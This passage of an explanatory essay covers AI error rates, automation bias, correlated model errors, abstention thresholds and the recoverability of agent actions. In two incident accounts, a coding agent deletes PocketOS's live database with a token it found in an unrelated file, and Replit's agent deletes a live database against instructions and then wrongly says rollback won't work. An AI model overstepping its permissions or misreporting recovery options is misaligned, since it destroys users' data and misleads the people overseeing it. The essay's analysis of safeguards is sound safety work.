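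Her objection applies more strongly to the failure rates than to the methods. The fault tree for the heated vessel revealed a shared sensor before anyone added failure rates, and a similar diagram could show that two AI checkers rely on the same faulty document. Physical systems can also fail systematically. The T2 reactor exploded because of a reaction its designers had not foreseen, and an identical reactor run in the same way could have exploded too.

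Software can also have a meaningful error rate. If a program fails on one in 1,000 of the inputs that people give it, a randomly chosen use has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, even though each of those inputs fails every time. But this rate depends on the users as well as the program, so it can change if different people use it.

### Error rates that change with the users

Suppose a language model errs on 2% of clearly worded medical questions and 20% of vague ones. Its developer tests it with nurses, who word 95% of their questions clearly, and finds an error rate of 2.9%. The developer then offers the same model to patients, who word only half of their questions clearly, and the error rate rises to 11%, almost four times as high.

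More testing with nurses would not reveal the problem. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for questions from the same mix of users.

The model may also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical safety arguments rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs and on a design that stays fixed after approval. Many AI applications run on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital could therefore test an assistant in March and unknowingly be using a different version in April.

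Hardware has a milder version of this problem. The bolts in the earlier example snapped about 60 times as often once beginners were tightening them too. But the bolt maker could measure how hard beginners twist and place them all on a single scale of force. Questions have no such scale, and two that look almost the same to a person may get answers of very different quality.

Some AI errors resemble random failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated wide disagreement as a sign that the model was making something up. This method detects errors that vary between attempts, but not a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

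For systematic errors, Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A skin-care assistant's domain might be common skin problems in adults who can describe their symptoms in English. The developer can then test the assistant with each group of users in that domain, and again after every update. The FDA similarly recommends testing an infusion pump separately with nurses and patients.

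A general chatbot has no obvious domain, and Khlaaf considers its risks intractable to evaluate without one. This seems too pessimistic, because a company can sample the questions people ask and check the answers. But the sample covers only past users. If a school gives the chatbot to 1,000 pupils, their questions could be quite different.

### False answers without symptoms

Physical failures often produce noticeable signs, such as a puddle under a leaking pipe or a squeal from a worn brake. A false answer from a language model can be as fluent as a true one, so readers may not notice the error unless they already know the subject or look it up.

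This contrast has exceptions on both sides. The vessel's broken alarm also gave no sign of failure until someone tested it. Some AI errors are easy to spot, such as code that won't run or a wrong sum that a calculator can check. Medical advice is much harder to check, especially for the people who most need it.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read a medical scenario written by doctors, then said which conditions might explain it and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

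On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms. Others got a correct suggestion from the model but didn't include it in their final answer.

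The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that a model's accuracy when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. The trial doesn't measure how many errors the public catches, because the researchers did not plant false answers. It used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a user can still overlook a correct suggestion among several wrong ones.

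Experiments that give users deliberately wrong advice measure more directly whether users catch errors. These experiments often find automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Unlike complacent users, who stop checking, users with automation bias may look at the evidence and still accept the wrong advice.

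*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
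|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a trial of an accurate system might have shown little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right. Even so, they were right on fewer than half of these mammograms, far below the nine in ten errors that the hypothetical expert catches in the earlier examples. However, the radiologists were not responsible for real patients, and the researchers had given them reason to trust the system.

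Other experiments suggest that experience helps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians decide how to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. For the conditions on which the AI tended to err, 62% of decisions were correct without AI and 50% were correct when the clinicians saw its predictions. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. The comparison between these groups was exploratory, and the study was too small to test it formally.

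*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of breast-imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists. More training was also strongly protective, but the group was too small to show how much it helps.

People may be responding to advice in general rather than to AI in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. A designer therefore can't expect an AI label to make readers sceptical enough.

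Training in how to use AI isn't enough to protect users from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% on average. The other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

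If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger. The trial had no group without the course for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### When citations make errors harder to catch

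An obvious remedy is to show readers where an answer comes from. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that programs show the exact passages they used, point out conflicting sources, and decline to answer when the evidence is weak. It also warns that citing a document can make a claim seem credible even when the document doesn't support it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a program that looks up medical texts before answering, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

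Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question, since no group reconsidered without CORA.

The citations seemed to matter a great deal when CORA was wrong and the physician had first written down the right answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no cited passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

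The numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings were not randomly assigned. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined both to see support in a passage and to change their mind. The result is still plausible because a passage about the right disease can look like evidence without establishing the answer. A program could instead highlight the sentence that is supposed to prove the claim and display a clear notice when it has found none. Chanda and colleagues propose testing similar designs.

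Published rates of automation bias can differ greatly because researchers count different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts, who dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include cases where this could not happen because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted the same way, the rate of harmful changes in the CORA study was 3% (23 of 736). But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians in that study gave up a right one in 15 of 23 cases (65%).

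A hospital needs the error rate across all decisions to estimate how many patients AI advice will harm, but a designer judging how well readers block errors needs the share of wrong answers they catch, which is the interception rate in the expected-harm formula. A study that reports only overall accuracy can hide this rate.

### Copies that err together

If one reader can't reliably catch an error, a designer may add another checker. Whether this works depends on how often the two err on the same cases. For two checkers that each err with probability *p*:

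**chance that both err = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)**

If two checkers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both err on the same answer 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%, and when one is wrong, the other is wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. Adding the second checker then reduces missed errors by 45%, compared with 90% if its errors were independent.

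John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 study. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed together on a few. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programmers had made mistakes in the same places.

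Their experiment shows that a designer can't calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates. A vote among three versions can still be more reliable than a typical single version.

Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

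The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation of 0.6. Part of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys, since two good models that both give the true answer will both be marked wrong. Even so, it would be unwise to count a second language model as an independent barrier without measuring how often the two models fail together on the task.

Every copy of an AI model contains the same learned errors from the start, so thousands of people may get the same false answer on the same day. Mechanical parts can also share weaknesses, for example if two bolts come from the same bad batch, but they usually wear out at different times, so an inspector who finds one cracked may be able to replace the other. However, the developer of an AI model can correct every copy at once, whereas replacing a car part means bringing each car to a garage.

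Using models from different developers can reduce shared errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors read ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a coloured light with the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

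This is encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. The light might be less useful for ChatGPT's own errors, some of which other models would also make. A better test would use wrong answers that a model produced on its own.

A person and a program may complement each other, because a program doesn't get tired on a night shift. Radpour (2026) therefore argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that developers should judge an AI by how much safer it makes the person using it, and that even a mediocre program can be worth having. If a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards, the program misses 30%, and their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both.

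If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the general formula for checkers with different error rates gives a combined miss rate of about 15%, which is still better than the worker's 20% alone. But the calculation assumes that she searches as carefully as before. If she becomes complacent and stops looking, she will miss 30% of the hazards. Radpour acknowledges that uncritical deference makes errors correlated and calls this the most dangerous case.

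The order of the checks could therefore matter. If the worker lists the hazards she sees before the program shows its own list, she at least has to make a full search, and she can then add what she missed. This suits a task where the aim is to collect as many hazards as possible, whereas the dermatologists had to choose between two answers and often gave up the right one.

### When to decline to answer

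A train can stop almost anywhere, but an answer has no stopped state, because once it is on the screen the reader can believe it and act on it. The nearest substitute is abstention, where the program declines to answer or hands the question to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that handing over works only if there is enough time. A program that makes decisions in milliseconds needs something closer to a dead man's handle, which stops a train automatically when the driver lets go.

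A program that never answers is harmless and useless, so the designer has to choose how much risk of error to accept. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *B* the benefit of a right answer compared with no answer, *C* the cost of a wrong answer that the reader doesn't catch, and *d* the chance that the reader catches it. The average value of answering is then:

**(1 − p) × B − p × (1 − d) × C**

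Declining to answer has a value of zero. The program should therefore answer only if:

**p < B ÷ (B + (1 − d) × C)**

Suppose an uncaught error does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The limits for different readers are then as follows, taking *d* to be roughly the share of mammograms that the radiologists in Dratsch's study rated correctly despite wrong advice.

| Reader | Chance of catching an error | Answer only if the chance of error is below |
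|---|---|---|
| Invented novice | 10% | 5.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologist | 20% | 5.9% |
| Very experienced radiologist | 46% | 8.4% |
| Invented expert | 90% | 33% |

A hypothetical expert who catches nine in ten errors can safely use a program that is wrong a third of the time. In this table, the limit for very experienced radiologists is much closer to the novice's than to that expert's. A company should measure how many errors professionals catch before relaxing its limits for them.

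The service may have no information about a user's skill. If half of its users are experts who catch 90% of errors and half are novices who catch 10%, users miss half of all errors on average, and a single limit for everyone should be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 20), or about 9%. This is much closer to the limit for novices than to the limit for experts, because novices miss most of the errors that go uncaught.

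The formula assigns no loss to a caught error, although checking takes time, and assumes that readers accept every right answer. In the CORA study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the right one only 64% of the time. Readers may also find errors hardest to catch on the questions the program is most likely to get wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. A designer should therefore use a lower value of *d* for difficult questions.

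### Do novices lose most from a refusal?

The stricter limit for novices is meant to protect them, but it could also hurt them. An expert who gets no answer can work it out or ask a colleague, but a novice may have no other source of help, so a right answer is worth more to the novice.

Some evidence supports this. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested doctors on treatment decisions for stroke patients. With help from language models, the share of correct decisions rose from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no statistically significant gain, perhaps because they had less room to improve.

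*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that differences between doctors with more and less experience were no longer statistically significant once a language model had suggested diagnoses. Each group had only seven doctors, though, so real differences could easily have remained.

The formula can account for the objection because *B* is the benefit compared with no answer. If an uncaught error does 20 units of harm, a novice who catches 10% of errors has the same limit as an expert who catches 90% when a right answer is worth nine times as much to the novice. If it is worth five times as much, the novice's limit is 5 ÷ (5 + 18), or about 22%. Not every beginner therefore needs a program that refuses more often.

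The size of the benefit depends on whether novices can use the answer. The junior doctors knew enough to describe a case and understand a diagnosis. In Bean's trial, members of the public did no better with a language model than without one, which suggests that they benefited little from its knowledge. Better questions from the program might help them more than a looser limit. The program could ask a patient with chest pain whether the pain spreads to the arm, and give the emergency number without attempting a diagnosis.

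Declining to answer can also cause errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, some clinicians used a version of the AI that hid all of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, displaying "the model defers to you" instead. Accuracy on these decisions was 55%, compared with 50% with wrong predictions and 62% without AI, though the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

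The errors also shifted toward missed treatments. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment without AI and 42% when the program abstained, about as many as when it was wrong. They may have taken an abstention about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that abstaining didn't mean that. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, compared with two points among those who had. This was another exploratory comparison, and the experienced users also differed in age and profession.

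These results contradict the assumption that a reader who gets no answer does as well as before. When a missed treatment is the main danger, "Pneumonia not assessed: check for it yourself" might be a safer message than a polite deferral. Designers would have to test this message, because the clinicians had already received a similar explanation.

### Can a program tell when it is likely to be wrong?

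The limit is useful only if the program can estimate its chance of error. When a well-calibrated program reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Varshney warns against trusting confidence scores in cases unlike those in the training data. A simple model draws a boundary between, say, healthy and sick patients, and gives its highest confidence scores to cases far from that boundary. Where the training data include no similar patients, the boundary's position is largely arbitrary. Varshney therefore recommends sending rare combinations of features to a person, however high the confidence score.

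Language models can be well calibrated on some tasks. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that the original model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but that later training to make it a better assistant weakened the match. In early 2025, "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduced a set of very difficult academic questions, reported that leading models' stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The questions were selected because models got them wrong, so this overstates the gap on everyday questions, and those models are no longer current. But a user who asks an unusually hard question may still get a wrong answer stated with high confidence.

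*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of the share the model has never seen.

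A model could still learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess, as students do in exams that don't penalise wrong answers.

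OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated this with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but the newer one is better if an uncaught error does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. Still, 54% of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, far above even the 33% limit for the invented expert, so it should have declined more often on questions this hard.

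Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include a stated penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. This rule is equivalent to the abstention limit. For the expert who catches 90% of errors, the penalty would be (1 − 0.9) × 20 = 2 points, so the model should answer if it is more than 67% confident. For the novice who catches 10%, the penalty would be 18 points and the required confidence about 95%.

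Penalties would remove one reason to guess, but they can't make a model's confidence accurate. A model that is 99% confident of a falsehood would still answer. Companies may also hesitate to sell a chatbot that often declines to answer if customers prefer one that always answers.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off without assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to longer answers from language models in 2024. Their method works roughly as follows:

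1. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Take 1,000 earlier answers that people have checked. For each, find the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim.
3. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 901st.
4. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims. In their tests, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee this for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original text. Unlike a full refusal, this could still give a novice the parts of an answer that are likely to be right. However, an answer also counts as free of errors if the method has removed every claim, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains.

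The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same mix as the old ones, and it applies only on average. Suppose experts ask 80% of the questions and novices 20%. The method could meet its 90% guarantee by giving error-free answers to 95% of the experts' questions and only 70% of the novices'. A company that can identify its novices could set a separate cut-off for them, using answers to novices' questions. If it can't, it could apply the novices' cut-off to everyone, which would remove more correct claims from the experts' answers.

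## Making the mistakes of AI agents recoverable

A false answer usually does harm only after somebody believes it and acts on it. An AI agent acts directly, so a file or a customer's booking may be gone before anyone reads what the agent has done. The user then needs a way to restore what was lost. In two well-known cases, in July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents each deleted a company's live database. Both companies got their data back, one through copies it hadn't known about and the other through an undo function that the agent had said would not work.

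### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, an editor whose AI agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

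1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a long password that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.
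4. It sent one delete command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the live database and its backups, so both disappeared. The newest backup that Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and helped its customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

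No component broke; the token was valid, and Railway's system carried out the command. (Mondaq calls the command "unauthenticated", but both Crane and Railway show that it included a token.) The backups offered no protection because the same command deleted them, much as one faulty sensor disabled both the controller and the trip on the heated vessel.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far. Many news reports nevertheless called the reply a confession.

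### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Reports differ on how much of the data was recovered, mostly because some journalists relied on Crane's first post, written before the recovery. Skye Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes the last three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover it.

Later accounts contradict this. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Mason Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. The chief executive confirmed this. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says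 the data was recovered "apparently in full". Crane had harshly criticised Railway in public and had no obvious reason to help it, so the recovery almost certainly happened, though only the two companies can confirm that nothing was missing.

The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Crane could not see or use these copies himself. For more than 30 hours he did not know whether anyone could recover the database, and his customers did the emergency work even though the backups existed.

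### Replit's new defaults

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, so many of its users have little technical training. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying Replit when the agent deleted his live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

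The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway. A beginner who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data permanently.

According to SaaStr, Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customer data. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, a better rollback system, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. By default, Replit now lets the agent change the test database but only read the live one.

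PocketOS's agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such instructions may make an error less likely, but they can't stop a command that the agent sends anyway. Replit's new default can, because it keeps the agent from changing the live database. Railway's main remedy was to make volume deletions reversible. That helps if someone deletes the whole volume, but an agent could still overwrite thousands of bookings inside it.

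### Permissions that match the task

In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described two principles that apply to the PocketOS token. *Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the powers needed for the job. *Fail-safe defaults*, now often called deny by default, means the system refuses a request unless somebody has specifically permitted it.

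Deny by default protects against errors in the permissions. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a user can't do her work and complains, so the administrator soon learns of the error. If a system allows everything by default and the administrator forgets to forbid something, nobody complains, and the gap can stay open for years.

Crane writes that every token had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. Both are partly right, because Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one environment in a project, but none that allows only certain operations. A token for the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion. But Crane presumably needed to change the domains of live services, which would have required a token for the live environment,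 and that token might still have been able to delete the live data.

To choose the right token, a user has to know which environment the task involves and what else the token allows. She also has to know that an agent may find any token she leaves in a file. Crane runs a software company and didn't know what his token could do, so we can hardly expect a beginner to know.

Railway has since improved some of this. When a program connects through a login page, the user can choose which projects to share and whether to grant viewer, member or admin access. The access tokens this creates expire within an hour. Abdelwahab also says that Railway's own connection for agents has a fixed set of tools. An agent could still delete the wrong volume if one of those tools deletes volumes, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that an agent can't "go rogue".

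Railway also promoted a product called Guardrails after the incident. According to Railway's *Guardrails*, the product has three policies, none of which restricts deletion, and only customers on certain committed-spend plans can use it. A small company like PocketOS would gain little from it in a similar incident.

Narrow permissions interrupt work, because an agent that lacks a permission stops to ask for it. A user who gets many such requests may grant every permission to stop them. The best default therefore includes the permissions most tasks need, such as permission to change test data, so that further requests are rare enough for the user to consider each one.

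### Separate test and live environments

PocketOS had separate environments, but the token worked in both. Separate environments protect live data only if the agent's credentials don't work in the live one, and with Railway's tokens the user has to set up that restriction.

On Replit, the user has to know much less. Replit automatically connects the agent's sessions to the test database, while the published app uses the live one, so a beginner who has never heard of a staging environment gets the same protection as a professional.

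The user still has to know which database contains the real data. While Replit was introducing the change, a user in the forum thread *Development Database?* was puzzled to find live customer data under a new "Development Database" label. Someone who took the label literally might have let the agent experiment on that data. In another thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a commenter argues that managing two databases is second nature to software developers but that non-technical users need more help.

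The test and live versions also can never be completely separate, because changes that work in the test version eventually have to reach the live one. If the agent removes a column of customer addresses from the test database and the user publishes that change, the live addresses may be deleted too. Even an agent that can only read live data can send that data to the wrong person.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

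A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it with the same command or credentials as the original. Railway's *Backups* still warns, near the bottom of the page, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A user who has scheduled daily backups but never read the warning could reasonably think her data is safe.

Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, but for full isolation users have to make their own copies. Railway explains how to schedule a job that exports the database to separate storage. It also recommends a restore drill, where the user rebuilds the database from a copy and records how long it took and how old the copy was. These numbers show how long the business would be down and how much work it would lose. With a daily copy, it would lose at most a day's bookings, compared with the three months' worth missing from the backup that PocketOS first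 restored.

To do all this, the user has to write a configuration file, run database commands, and know that an untested backup may not work. An expert can do it in an afternoon, but a beginner who built an app by describing it to an agent will realistically have an isolated copy only if the host makes one by default.

Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes an easier option. Once the user clicks a button to turn it on, Railway continuously archives changes, so she can restore the database to a chosen moment in roughly the last four weeks, or the last seven days for one of the two database types. But she can't restore it to any time before she turned the option on, and people often learn about such options only after an accident.

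### Time to reverse a deletion

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced a 48-hour wait for volumes that people deleted on its website. Deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, remained immediate until after the PocketOS incident, when Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same wait for API deletions.

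The old arrangement made some sense when mostly engineers used the API. Abdelwahab writes that many customers now come to Railway through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the company designed for. A beginner's agent could therefore use the API, which had less protection than the website.

Delayed deletion requires no knowledge before the error, but afterwards somebody has to notice the loss and know how to reverse it. If the chance of noticing is the same in every hour, then:

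**chance of noticing too late = e^(−waiting period ÷ average time to notice)**

With a 48-hour wait, about 2% of mistaken deletions become permanent if they take an average of 12 hours to notice. If the average is 48 hours, as it might be for a rarely used archive, 37% become permanent. Extending the wait to a week would cut that to 3%. A 48-hour wait that starts at four on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens, so emailing the owner on Friday would also help.

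Delaying permanent deletion has drawbacks. The app stops working until someone restores the data, and a person deleting private records may want them gone immediately. A separate command for permanent deletion could serve that need, as long as the agent's ordinary credentials don't allow the agent to use it.

Users may also overestimate what the delay covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad describes how a command run inside the database deleted bookings and financial records. The customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but the volume was intact, so neither the delay nor the disaster backups applied. The customer suggested that Railway say plainly that these protections do not cover such commands.

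### Five classes of reversibility

An agent's software can treat risky actions differently only if it can identify beforehand which ones are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes for this purpose.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a database | Act |
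| R1, restorable | The user puts back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the user can remove | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access | Ask every time |
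| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the action | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

A command's class depends on its details as well as on the tool it uses, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. The software treats any command it does not recognise as R4, which applies the principle of deny by default to undoing.

For exact restoration, three conditions have to hold:

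1. There is a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The user can put that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's data was recoverable because Railway kept disaster backups, but only Railway could restore it. By then, rental companies had spent a day working without their records. Delayed deletion now lets a user in the same position restore the data herself. To keep the mistake from affecting customers, she would have to do so before anyone outside the company noticed.

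The third condition also explains why a backup can't undo a disclosure. If an agent emails one customer's contract to another, the user can delete the message from her system, but the recipient has still read it. Restoring a backup from before the email might also remove her record of what the agent sent. Prevention matters more for disclosures than for deletions, because a waiting period helps only if it comes before the message is sent.

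### When undo erases later work

Restoring an earlier state may destroy everything that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent edited a file, sometimes a colleague then edited it too, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| Later edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
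| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

They found the same problem in a database. Removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also erased a row somebody had added in the meantime. A test that compared only the database before and after would have counted this as a success. In Git, a program that keeps successive versions of code, an undo command removed the latest change, which was a colleague's, and left the agent's change in place.

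Replit's rollback carries a similar risk because, according to a warning quoted by The Stack, it also reverses the user's own edits and any database changes made after the chosen point. Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids overwriting anything by building the restored database next to the live one. But the user then has to work out which records to copy across, which is much harder than clicking "undo". PocketOS probably faced this problem, because its customers were already using the old backup when Railway recovered the newer data.

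An action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box and then reopened it, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. With an editor that supported formatting, all three lost the text. A user who has recovered a draft once by reopening a tab may wrongly expect this to work everywhere.

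Novices are especially likely to use undo without thinking about later work, since they may not know that a rollback covers the whole project. A safer undo function would list what it is about to erase, or save the current state first so that the user can reverse the undo.

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the software would have asked for approval. In some runs, malicious text had led the agent to do something harmful. They could link the harm to a specific action in 29 of these runs.

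| Rule | Harmful actions that would trigger a prompt | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes, with a record of the session | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

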